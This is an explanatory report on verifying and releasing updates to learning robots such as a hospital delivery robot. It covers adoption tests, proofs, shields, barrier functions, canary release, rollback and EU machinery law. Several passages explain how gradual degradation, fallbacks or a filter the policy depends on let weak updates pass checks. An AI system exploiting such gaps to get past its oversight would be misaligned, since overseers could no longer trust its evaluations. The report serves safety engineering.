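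After each attempt, software cuts the recording into skills, such as picking up a cup. One judge reads the program and its output, and another watches the video. If both accept a skill, it goes into the training data, even if the attempt as a whole failed.

The system considers training only when at least 30 attempts have supplied useful data, ten of them since any previous training. A language model then decides whether to train or wait, based on the available data, recent failures and earlier updates. If it chooses to train, it names up to four skills for the update to improve. As in RECAP, the system trains each candidate from the original parameters on all the data collected for the task.

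The candidate then works on real tasks for a trial window of up to 25 attempts in simulation, or 10 on the physical robot. The orchestrator tries the candidate first on the skills it should improve. If the candidate fails, the orchestrator can fall back to the incumbent or to scripted movements. To pass, the candidate must satisfy

succ(W) ≥ b − 0.1

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − 0.1 for every checked skill s

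Here succ(W) is the task success rate during the window, and b is the incumbent's rate over up to 30 recent attempts. The second line covers skills that earlier updates added. It compares how often calls to each skill finish under the candidate and under the incumbent, and applies only when the candidate has made at least five calls to that skill. A call can count as finished when the arm stops moving, even if it failed at its purpose.

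The system adopts a candidate that passes both inequalities only if a language-model reviewer also confirms, from records of each call, that the candidate itself performed the target skills. The system can end the window early to reject a candidate, but never to adopt one. If fewer than five attempts used the candidate, the system discards it for lack of evidence.

Each time a candidate is adopted or rejected on evidence, the software revises the orchestrator's notes. A note such as "use scripted movements for the red block, because the policy drops it" may be out of date once the policy has changed, but the orchestrator would keep following it and never discover this. A rejected candidate's failures could also lead the orchestrator to avoid the incumbent. The software therefore marks advice against using the policy as unverified, rather than deleting it, so that later attempts can check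 it.

### What verification added

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the system on ten simulated tasks, with 100 working attempts and then 50 tests on each.

| Version | Mean success in tests |
|---|---|
| Policy frozen, notes updated | 64.8% |
| New policy every 30 attempts, no verification | 65.8% |
| ROBO-COP | 73.8% |

ROBO-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidates. It also succeeded slightly more often than the other versions while learning, so the trial windows did not worsen its overall performance.

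The gain over the frozen policy varied widely between tasks. One block-sorting task accounts for 5.4 points of the 9-point average gain. On that task, the frozen policy fell from 61 per cent during its working attempts to 6 per cent in the tests. On three of the six tasks where ROBO-COP adopted an update, it did worse in the tests than the frozen policy, by 6, 14 and 18 points. On another task, it rejected both candidates and still beat the frozen policy by 30 points, which only different notes or chance could explain. With one learning run per task, it is hard to say how much of the average gain came from better adoption decisions.

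On the physical robot, each of three tasks had 50 working attempts and 20 tests.

| Task | Decision | Frozen policy | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Trained, then rejected | 40% | 40% |
| Lidded pot | Trained, then adopted | 35% | 70% |
| Mustard and carrots | Did not train | 40% | 40% |

The mean success rate rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent, entirely because successes with the lidded pot rose from 7 in 20 to 14 in 20. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The rejected update did little harm during its trial, since ROBO-COP succeeded in 44 per cent of its working attempts on that task, compared with 46 per cent for the frozen version.

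For the third task, Zhang and colleagues also forced an update and installed it without verification. Successes fell from 8 in 20 to 4 in 20. They take this as confirmation that waiting was right, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30 per cent of the time.

### What ten trials can establish

If the incumbent succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts, a candidate passes ROBO-COP's task check with at least 3 successes in 10.

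| Candidate's true success rate | Chance of passing, 10 attempts | Chance of passing, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Below 1% |
| 20% | 32% | 11% |
| 40% | 83% | 85% |

A test of ten attempts is therefore enough to catch a candidate that almost never works, but it often passes one that succeeds half as often as the incumbent, and it rejects an equally good one about 17 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the incumbent's success rate is exactly 40 per cent, but in practice that rate is estimated from 30 attempts or fewer. Fallbacks also make a bad candidate look better than it is, because the incumbent may finish the task for it.

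The skill check has the same weakness. If the incumbent finishes 90 per cent of its calls and the candidate makes five, the candidate needs to finish at least four. A candidate with a true completion rate of 60 per cent would pass about a third of the time. The reviewer also reads individual calls, which adds evidence that these calculations leave out, but nobody has measured how often the reviewer is wrong.

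A short window also gives almost no information about rare events. If one trip in 500 involves an emergency, there is a 98 per cent chance that ten trips include none. The fallback would not help much either. It is useful when a robot drops a block and can try again, but it comes too late after a collision.

### Tests for gains, cases and networks

A new pair of gains is the easiest candidate to test, because engineers can calculate its commands without moving the robot. They can run last month's recorded positions through the formula and list every moment at which the new gains would make the robot reverse, or drive towards a person faster than it did under the current gains. This immediately reveals the dead spot between two people. It does not show how people would respond to the new motion, so the next steps are to simulate the listed moments and test the worst of them on the real robot.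 Because the formula is so simple, a formal proof may also be possible.

Engineers testing a new case first need to find out where the robot would use it. They can do this by rerunning retrieval on old logs with the case added. If the software would have chosen it on 60 of last month's 1,200 trips, they can concentrate on the situations in those 60, including any in which people cannot step aside. This works when retrieval uses a fixed distance measure. If the software blends neighbouring cases, the new one can change behaviour wherever it has any weight. If a language model picks written notes, engineers have to compare the robot's behaviour with and without the new note across a wide range of tasks.

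A language model can also judge whether to admit a note, but a low rate of false admissions may be misleading. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested software agents and found that the strongest judge wrongly admitted only 7.7 per cent of unsuitable entries, against 22.8 to 28.5 per cent for the others. Yet only 41 per cent of its decisions were correct, the lowest share of any judge, because it withheld more than half of all entries. The same could happen with a robot's notes, so engineers should also count the useful ones that a judge keeps out.

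A retrained network needs the broadest test, since any skill may have changed, including some that the new recordings never showed. But testing 40 skills with 431 trials each would take more than 17,000 trials for one configuration. It would also produce false alarms. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a loss, 40 comparisons will produce two false alarms on average even when no skill has got worse.

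It makes sense to divide the trials unequally among the skills. Simulation can screen all 40 skills, and a sequential test on real robots can determine whether the skill that prompted the update has improved. Most of the remaining real trials should go to a short list of skills the robot must not lose, such as stopping for people and leaving the lift when the alarm sounds. Before they see the candidate's results, engineers should write that list and set the largest drop in performance they would accept on each skill.

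## Proofs and run-time limits on what an updated robot can do

Tests cover only the situations that engineers try. Even after 300 successful emergency stops, the delivery robot could still fail almost 1 per cent of the time. Engineers can sometimes prove instead that a configuration has a property in every situation their model describes. They can also enforce a limit while the robot runs, by correcting any command that would exceed that limit.

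| Approach | What it covers | What it relies on | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A sample of situations | The sample resembles real use | Run the trials again |
| Proof | Every situation in a model | The model matches the robot and its surroundings | Check that the proof still applies |
| Run-time limit | Whatever the robot meets | The sensors and brakes work as assumed | Nothing, if the update leaves the limit and its inputs alone |

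### A speed limit for every pair of gains

Suppose the hospital wants the delivery robot never to command more than 2 metres per second. The command is the sum of two vectors, and a sum is never longer than its parts laid end to end, so

speed ≤ g1·(length of goal vector) + g2·(length of avoidance vector)

The goal vector has length 1. The avoidance vector has no fixed limit, because each person nearby can add a push of up to 1. The engineers therefore make the software shorten it to 1.2 whenever it is longer, which gives

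speed ≤ g1 + 1.2·g2

If g1 is between 0 and 1.1 and g2 is between 0 and 0.75, the commanded speed can't exceed 2 metres per second. Engineers can therefore accept any pair of gains that a learning method proposes within those bounds without testing its speed. The bounds exclude gains of 1 and 1, which fitted the porter's path around the nurse, because they could produce 2.2 metres per second. The robot would reach that speed with people close behind it, when the push away from them adds to the pull of the goal. Engineers who test only with people in front would miss this.

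The proof covers speed and nothing else. Gains of 0 and 0 also pass, and that robot never leaves the kitchen.

A proof can also guarantee behaviour that sounds desirable but isn't. With the shortened avoidance vector, the robot's speed towards its goal is always at least g1 − 1.2·g2, which is 0.1 for g1 = 1 and g2 = 0.75. The robot can therefore no longer get stuck between two people, but it will also keep moving forward when a patient walks straight at it.

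### Solvers that check rules and repair them

When there are too many rules to analyse by hand, engineers can use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check the speed limit, they would use it to search for permitted gains and an avoidance vector that together give a speed above 2 metres per second. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the limit is proved. If it finds some, they describe a case in which the robot would exceed the limit.

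Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair*, use a solver to correct a robot's rules. One of their robots plays football by switching between behaviours such as intercepting the ball and kicking it, and its rules for switching contain 11 adjustable numbers. A person marks a moment in a recording when the robot should have switched. The software puts the values recorded at that moment into the rules, which leaves only the adjustable numbers unknown. The solver then trades off satisfying more corrections against making smaller changes to the numbers. In a simplified example with four numbers, the robot had reached the ball without kicking it, and changing one number was enough to fix this.

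Suppose the delivery robot takes the service lift when a corridor has more than 6 people per ten metres. A porter marks two trips, saying that the robot should have taken the lift at 5 people and was right to use the corridor at 4. The smallest repair lowers the threshold to just under 5. If a second porter says that the corridor was the right choice at 5, no threshold satisfies both porters, and the software can offer alternative repairs.

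After repair, Holtz and colleagues' simple attacker outperformed a more complicated, expert-tuned one that had won the lower-bracket finals at RoboCup 2017, a robot football tournament. Engineers can also read such an update directly, since it consists of a few changed numbers. However, the solver checks the new rules only against the marked moments, so their behaviour elsewhere still needs a test or a separate proof. The method also assumes that the rules already have the right structure, so it can't add a check for wheelchairs to a rule that only counts people.

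### Behaviours built from checked parts

A proof about one movement can be reused when a robot learns to combine movements. Suppose engineers have proved that "drive to the lift" always ends within 20 centimetres of a mark on the floor, and that "enter the lift" works from anywhere within 30 centimetres of that mark. The two movements will then work in sequence, whether a person or the robot combined them.

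*Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) applies a similar idea to behaviours that a language model assembles from ready-made movements, called motion primitives. Each primitive specifies when it can start and where it should leave the robot. A run counts as a success only if the behaviour finishes and every primitive ends where it should.

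Despite the paper's title, the check is a statistical test that uses the same arithmetic as the staged emergency stops. If 300 runs from randomly chosen starting conditions all succeed, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the behaviour works from at least 99 per cent of the conditions in the sampled range. The structure still helps engineers, because a failed run shows which primitive missed its target.

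### A robot with verified choices

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified the part of a robot that chooses between actions. They used two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which stood in for a human. The other predicted where the "human" was heading, simulated its own options and chose one using ranked rules. These rules, taken from Asimov's laws of robotics as a familiar test case, required the robot to protect the human first, then obey orders, then protect itself. If the "human" was heading for danger, the robot also considered three points where it could step in the way.

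Because the rules were explicit, the researchers could use model checking, which tries every possible combination of inputs to the decision program. With two options, there were 1,192 states, and each of three properties took less than a minute to prove. With three options, the researchers abandoned the check after a week. It finished only after they added assumptions, for example that if option A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. The check then covered about 1.7 million states and took 64 to 76 hours per property.

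Bremner and colleagues consider three options sufficient because the robot generates three of its own when the human is in danger. In those trials, however, it compared five options: the three it generated and the two it already had. The rules compare options in pairs, so the result probably extends to five, but the model checker did not verify this.

The proof also takes the robot's predictions as given. In one trial, the robot chose correctly given its predictions, but it had slightly misjudged walking times and so reached the human from the side instead of head-on.

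Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, say that existing verification methods also work for learned rules that a machine stores explicitly, such as the principle that the Andersons' software derives from ethicists' judgements. Behaviour learned purely from data is harder to verify, and engineers may have to rely on testing.

This claim is convincing for the decision itself, but less so for the whole robot. A rule such as "choose the action with the lower risk of harm" is easy to read, but the estimate of harm may come from a neural network that nobody can verify. Readable rules can also take a lot of computation to check, as happened when the number of options rose from two to three.

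Explicit rules can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a simulated smart home that was meant to evacuate people during a fire at night. It followed an ethical principle that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Its designers had given the lights a small negative score for using energy. People needed the lights to find their way out, so using them counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system did not evacuate anyone. It had applied its rules correctly, so Dennis and Fisher recommend checking both that a program follows its rules and that the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios.

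### How far proofs about neural networks reach

A common way to verify a neural network is to start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the output. These ranges are often wider than necessary. If x is between 0 and 1 and the software treats two copies of x as unrelated, it will conclude that x − x is between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The extra width can build up through the layers until the final range is too wide to prove anything.

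Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges helps. In the example, handling 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5. But cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 cases, and a camera image has thousands of inputs. Modern tools choose their splits much more carefully, but large networks are still difficult to verify.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks on which the competing tools were tried:

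| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Two reduced vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million |

Even a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters is over 20 times the size of VGG16. The table shows what the tools attempted, and they may have proved less. Some of the VGG16 problems are also limited to whether changing a single pixel could change the label.

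A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural-network verification an open problem. They also tightened the competition's rules on rounding. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can push an output very close to a limit past it. A proof about a robot should therefore leave some margin.

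Robots pose a further difficulty because each command changes what the network will see next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that check a controller together with the machine it drives. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed while the car in front brakes. The tools must show that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 decisions, from a narrow range of starting conditions. Sasaki and colleagues say that the tools still cannot check very large networks.

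To prove that a camera-driven robot never drives at a person, engineers would have to specify mathematically which images contain a person, and faster tools would not remove that obstacle. One problem in the 2025 competition avoids it for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so there are only four inputs. But a proof then covers only the images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

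### Shields and trusted controllers

If engineers can't verify a large network, they can put a smaller component that they can verify, called a shield, between the network and the motors. The shield checks each proposed action and blocks or corrects unsafe ones. *Your Model Already Knows*, a 2026 paper on safety filters, describes earlier systems that do this for vision-language-action models. One corrects the model's actions to avoid collisions, and another enforces safety rules based on what objects are, without changing the policy.

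A shield for the delivery robot could limit its speed according to the space in front of it. Leaving out the reaction time, its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where b is the braking. To stop within a clearance d, it needs

v ≤ √(2·b·d)

With 0.5 metres of clearance and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the speed limit is √2, or about 1.4, metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it falls to about 0.94 metres per second.

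The Simplex arrangement, a design from control engineering, switches between two complete controllers. An untrusted controller, such as a newly trained network, normally drives the robot. A monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller before it is too late for that controller to make the robot safe. For the delivery robot, the trusted controller might only brake in a straight line. At 1 metre per second, with the same reaction time, the robot needs 0.55 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch before the clearance gets that small.

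Pairing a run-time monitor with a trusted controller suits a robot that keeps learning, because engineers can verify both once and then replace the network as often as they like. But they have to check what the parts share. For example, if the network and the monitor use the same person detector, updating the detector also changes the monitor.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects a command gradually as danger approaches, so it avoids a sudden switch. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the delivery robot, h could be the clearance to the nearest person. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

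dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When the clearance is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, the rate at which it may shrink also approaches zero, so a robot that starts safe stays safe as long as it can carry out the corrected commands.

Suppose α is 2 per second and a person is standing still, straight ahead, with a clearance of 0.5 metres. The robot may then approach at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second. If its policy outputs a velocity of 1.4 metres per second forward and 0.3 to the right, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality, which reduces the forward speed to 1 metre per second. The filter does not change the sideways speed, because moving sideways does not reduce the clearance.

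The brakes must also be strong enough to make these corrections. As the robot approaches, the filter requires a deceleration of α times its speed. At 1 metre per second this is 2 metres per second squared, the most the brakes can deliver. If the robot were cruising at 1.4 metres per second, the filter would start to slow it at 0.7 metres and require 2.8 metres per second squared, which is too much. Lowering α to 1.4 would fix this, because the robot would start slowing at 1 metre.

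### Training with a filter and then removing it

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a barrier function during reinforcement learning. In simulation, a filter corrected the policy's unsafe actions, and the reward penalised the policy for needing correction. The researchers then ran the policy without the filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their reasons for removing the filter included the robot's limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position and movement.

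The G1 steered around obstacles even when its operator's command would have made it hit them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the barrier function, the robot caught its feet on the steps and stumbled.

The success rates come from a much simpler simulation, in which a point-like robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Each policy was tested on 1,000 random layouts.

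| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter had learned to depend on it, but with the filter running, it looked as good as the policy trained with both. Engineers who test a candidate behind a shield should therefore record how often the shield intervenes, since a good result may be due mostly to the shield.

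Without a filter at run time, most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, because the success rates of 92.7 and 91.9 per cent are too close to separate. Adding the filter to training helped more when the simulation randomly disturbed the robot's motion, with a success rate of 91.7 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent without it.

Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues treat CBF-RL as a way to limit how far an update can move a robot from safe behaviour. However, it limits what the robot does during training and does not check the finished policy. A later round of fine-tuning could erase the safe behaviour the policy has learned, but it would not remove a filter outside the network. A hospital that updates its robot regularly should probably keep the filter running if the robot's computer and sensors allow it.

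### Hazards that the limit leaves out

A limit protects people only from the hazards that engineers have described. The braking limit of 1.4 metres per second assumes that the person ahead is standing still. If a patient is walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second, they will cover 0.84 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot needs to stop, which is more than the clearance of 0.5 metres.

Engineers can add the patient's speed to the model. Nguyen and colleagues describe barrier functions that predict how a person's hand will move and widen the safety margin when the prediction is uncertain. Other hazards, such as spilling soup or frightening someone, need their own limits or have to be left to testing. A limit that covers only some hazards is still useful, because it applies to every new policy, including one that passed its adoption test by luck.

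The model used to set a limit can also become out of date. If the brakes wear until they deliver 1.4 metres per second squared instead of 2, a robot travelling at the permitted speed needs 0.71 metres to stop and overshoots by 21 centimetres. The engineers can calculate the limit for worn brakes from the start, which lowers it to about 1.2 metres per second. They can also have the software measure every stop and alert them when the deceleration falls below the assumed value. Bremner and colleagues describe a general version, in which a monitor detects violations of the assumptions behind a proof and can react when the robot is no longer operating in a verified state.

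A limit can stop the robot from doing its job, and a shield can score well on safety just by keeping the robot still. Whether this happens depends largely on how the engineers write the limit. If the delivery robot must never move within 0.5 metres of a person, it will stop in the lunchtime crowd and stay there. The barrier function would let it creep forward more and more slowly, much as the porter did, which gives people time to step aside.

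Some limits conflict however they are expressed. A robot that must keep its distance from people and must never block a fire door can't obey both if someone traps it in the doorway. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method for such cases that breaks the limits as little as possible. The robot can then keep moving, but it is no longer guaranteed to stay within its limits, and the hospital has to decide beforehand which limit to relax.

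## Releasing, reversing and approving an update

Some bad updates will pass every test, and run-time limits cover only the hazards that engineers anticipated. Engineers can reduce the remaining harm with a staged release, in which they gradually give the candidate control of the robot and keep the incumbent ready to take back control.

### From candidate to incumbent

For the delivery robot, the sequence could be:

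1. Save the candidate under a version number, with everything it depends on.
2. Reject it if it changes the robot's behaviour too much at once.
3. Test it against the incumbent.
4. Run it on a working robot without letting it control the motors.
5. Give it control of one robot, or of one kind of trip.
6. Monitor the results, then adopt the candidate everywhere or roll back.

Each version of the driving policy has to record the braking settings, the person detector, the stored notes and the body model, as well as the gains or the network. Updates that are each acceptable alone can cause a problem together, as two did when they produced the long stopping distance.

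The size limit is easy to set for gains. If the software caps the avoidance vector at 1.2, changing g2 by 0.05 changes the commanded velocity by at most 0.06 metres per second. But ten such updates in the same direction change g2 by 0.5, so engineers also need to limit the total change from a fixed older version. For a network, they can compare the old and new versions' commands on a fixed set of recorded situations.

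In the fourth step, often called a shadow run, the candidate receives live sensor data and calculates commands, which the software records but does not send to the motors. Suppose g2 is 0.75 in the incumbent and 0.85 in the candidate. Between two people standing side by side, the incumbent creeps forward at 0.1 metres per second, while the candidate would have backed away at 0.02. The log records this difference without risk to patients. It does not show how the candidate's trip would have ended, because the incumbent drives on, the people step aside, and the next sensor readings come from a place the candidate might never have reached.

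Software engineers call the fifth step a canary release. Leaving the other robots on the existing version gives a fair comparison, since a busy week in the corridors affects both groups. Rare events are still hard to compare, because a single robot making 40 trips a day has a 57 per cent chance of going a week without an emergency stop.

### Five constraints on an update

Nguyen and colleagues propose five constraints on any update to a humanoid. Most of them correspond to a step in the sequence.

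| Constraint | What it requires | Where it enters the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | One update moves the robot only a limited distance | Size limit |
| Verification | The candidate passes checks in a simulator or learned world model | Tests before release |
| No loss of protected skills | No safety-critical measure gets worse | Tests and monitoring |
| Agreement with operators' intent | The robot's goals remain those of its operators and users | No standard step |
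| Human power to pause or reverse | People can stop the updating, restore an earlier state and lock critical parts | Versions, limited exposure and rollback |

The size limit can vary with how uncertain the world model's predictions are. After a technician replaces a humanoid's gripper, for example, the model predicts grasps poorly because it was trained with the old one. The software should then allow only small corrections to grasping until the robot has practised with the new gripper.

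Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents the loss of protected skills. ROBO-COP, which runs on robot arms, comes fairly close, but its rule lets each checked skill drop by up to ten percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also find that current safeguards mostly don't cover updates to the body model.

The requirement that a robot's behaviour match its operator's intent is the hardest constraint to turn into a procedure. A hospital delivery robot that has learned to drive boldly could change its behaviour gradually, pass its simulations and keep its emergency stops, yet still frighten patients, which the hospital never intended. Someone has to check what behaviour the reward or the stored notes now encourage and judge whether the hospital would approve of it.

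Of the five, only the human power to pause or reverse an update still helps after the update is adopted. Part of it might be automated. ShieldAgent turns written policies into rules and checks another software agent's actions against them, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking proposed updates in a similar way. ShieldAgent had a recall of 90.1 per cent, so it missed about one violation in ten.

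Other robot systems have larger gaps. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, looked for adoption tests and rollback in recent work. They found no report of either for ENPIRE and REVOLVE, which retrain policies from real robots' attempts. Yu's AgenticRobotics has an adoption test but no reported way to reverse a bad update once it is in service. PhyAgentOS and CaP-X also lack reports of both, but they change written lessons and program code, which engineers can restore by ordinary means and, unlike a retrained network, can read before release.

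### Twelve damaged updates

Qin and colleagues then measured the drawbacks of an adoption test and a rollback rule on one system, a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg into a hole. Four neural networks, which they call skill modules, control the robot in turn, and reinforcement learning retrains them in every round.

In three of 13 rounds, the researchers damaged the candidate update by adding random noise to its parameters. They ran this with four random seeds, which gave 12 damaged updates for each of three release rules. The first rule is to adopt every candidate. The second is to give the candidate and the incumbent 30 attempts each and adopt the candidate only if its mean reward is within 10 per cent of the incumbent's. The third is to adopt every candidate but restore the previous version if reward falls more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds.

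| Release rule | Damaged updates | Mean fall in reward | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | All 12 adopted | 14.5% | 0.9 (one never recovered) |
| Test first | All 12 rejected | None | 0 |
| Adopt, then watch for a drop | 9 of 12 reversed | 17.6% | 0.9 |

Testing first was almost certain to get a perfect score, because Qin and colleagues chose the noise so that the damage would clearly exceed the 10 per cent margin. The actual damage was between 16.0 and 36.4 per cent. The result shows that the test stops large, obvious faults, but it gives no evidence about a loss of 5 per cent or about a rare skill whose loss barely changes the average reward.

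The test also rejected 22.5 per cent of the undamaged candidates, meaning those to which nobody had added noise. Some of these rejections may not have been false alarms, because ordinary training can also make a network worse, and the researchers did not establish which of the rejected candidates were better than the incumbent. The rate was zero with two of the seeds and 40 and 50 per cent with the others, so an engineer who adopts this test might lose no good updates or a large share of them.

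The drop detector caught nine of the 12 damaged updates, but the experiment is closer to four observations than to 12, because the detector caught all three damaged updates in each of three runs and none in the fourth. In the fourth run, the drops were 6.0, 9.5 and 13.4 per cent, all below the threshold of 15. The detector never reversed an undamaged update. When Qin and colleagues later tried different amounts of noise, it missed all the milder damage, as expected from its threshold.

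Recovery took as long with the detector as without it, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. Rollback would probably matter more on a hospital robot that retrains once a week, since engineers could restore the old version within minutes instead of waiting for the next round of training.

Both rules compare the robot only with its recent past. If every candidate is 7 per cent worse than the one before, each passes the 10 per cent test, and reward is never more than about 13.5 per cent below the median of the last three rounds. After ten such updates, the robot has lost more than half its reward without triggering either rule. Engineers can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with one fixed version.

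### A shield that stopped the robot

In the same study, Qin and colleagues tested a shield on six simulated tasks by injecting unsafe movements. On the five tasks with one arm, it removed between 98.2 and 100 per cent of safety violations. On the two-armed task it removed only 34.9 per cent, largely because it monitored only one arm. With the shield running, the robot did not complete a task in any of its 300 attempts.

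The engineers had put a forbidden zone in the middle of the space where the arm had to work. Whenever the arm came within 8 centimetres of the zone, the shield set the arm's whole action to zero. This happened on 75 to 100 per cent of steps, depending on the task. Most of the violations disappeared because the robot was barely moving.

The zero success rate is weak evidence that the shield was at fault. Without the shield, the robot also failed every attempt on five of the six tasks, and four of those five used untrained networks. On the sixth, it succeeded in one in 50 attempts. The share of discarded actions is much better evidence against the shield.

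An earlier evaluation recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, so a shield that blocked everything would have scored as close to ideal. In that version, a fault also kept the software from passing the arm's position to the shield, which instead used a default point inside the forbidden zone. Supplying the real position did not help, because the zone was still in the way. Qin and colleagues recommend checking that a shield allows a known good movement before testing it against unsafe ones. The shield was not running during the release experiments, so its faults did not affect them.

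### Records that do not match the software

Qin and colleagues also found that their own documentation was wrong. It described four modules, each covering one phase of the task (reach, grasp, lift or place), but each module's network had trained on the whole task, and a clock switched control from one to the next. The documentation also listed learning from demonstrations and automatic code writing as active, but neither had ever run.

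With the same total training, a single network reached a best success rate of 95.0 per cent on average, compared with 3.3 per cent for the four networks taking turns by the clock. The four often got the peg into the hole, but then the clock switched control to another network, which usually lost the position. Letting whichever network had inserted the peg keep control raised success from 3.3 to 26.7 per cent without any retraining.

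Hospital engineers could make the same mistake if they test a new lift-entering skill and a new corridor skill separately, because they may miss a fault in the software that switches between them. A version record should therefore include that software, and a program should generate the record from what is actually running.

### Why going back can fail

A rollback restores an old configuration, but not the conditions in which it worked. The delivery robot's original gains suited empty corridors. If the hospital replaces them when the corridors fill up, then rolls back because the robot now blocks doorways, the robot will again drive into narrow gaps between people.

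Restoring an earlier policy can also leave notes in the robot's memory that are no longer true. For example, after an update that makes it faster, the robot may store the note "Ward 4 takes six minutes". If engineers restore the slower policy but keep the notes, the robot will leave the kitchen too late. Restoring the old notes as well fixes this but deletes newer facts, such as which lift is out of order. Qin and colleagues had a similar fault in their own system. After a rollback, the best score stored for a module could still belong to the removed version, so the software might compare later candidates with the wrong score.

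Training data can also bring a fault back. The rejected version's trips remain in the logs, and the next candidate may learn the same behaviour from them unless engineers remove or relabel those trips.

The robot's body may also have changed since the old version last ran. If that version had learned to correct its steering for a worn wheel, and a technician has since replaced the wheel, rolling back makes the robot veer to one side.

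Engineers should therefore treat the old version as a candidate that needs testing. They can rerun a short set of safety tests after any large change to the building, the robot's body or the stored notes, to check that the old version still works before they need it. They can also keep a simpler fallback, such as stopping and calling a porter, but a humanoid can't always stop safely because it may fall over. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, a separate controller that predicts when a fall is unavoidable and moves the robot to reduce the damage.

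### Approval under EU machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives 14 January, which the EU has since corrected.

Under this law, an independent body must assess six categories of product before sale. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machinery with built-in systems that have such behaviour, although the body has to assess only those systems.

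Both categories cover only systems that perform a safety function, which the law defines as carrying out a protective measure against a risk. If only g2 keeps the delivery robot from hitting people, software that keeps learning g2 is probably covered. If a separate device with fixed software stops the robot before contact, the manufacturer can argue that the gains affect only comfort and punctuality. Such a fixed shield may therefore simplify approval as well as engineering.

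People disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a system that a manufacturer trains and then freezes, such as a person detector. The term is not among the law's 38 definitions. The narrow reading excludes such a system because a frozen network does not evolve, and because the word would be redundant if it covered every use of machine learning. The broad reading includes it because the word describes behaviour that came from data instead of a programmer's instructions.

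The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but the law's purpose gives the broad one some support. One ground for listing a dangerous category is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and a frozen network can be just as hard to assess as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading also has an odd result for a manufacturer that retrains its detector every month and installs a new frozen version. The robots' behaviour would keep changing, but arguably no single version would be self-evolving. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer with a frozen safety network would be wise to ask an assessment body early.

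The law also treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. If the hospital's own engineers installed the faster driving and gentler braking, and the robot then needed a new protective device that altered its safety control system, the change would be substantial and the hospital would take on the manufacturer's duties for that robot.

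A robot's learning is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it, even if it increases a risk. The law instead addresses planned learning before sale, by requiring the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards from intended changes in the robot's behaviour. The robot must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. These last two requirements resemble two of the five constraints, bounded change and human power to intervene.

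### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

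| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect and machinery moves to the other list |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including its independent assessments |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date. The AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply directly to products such as medical devices |

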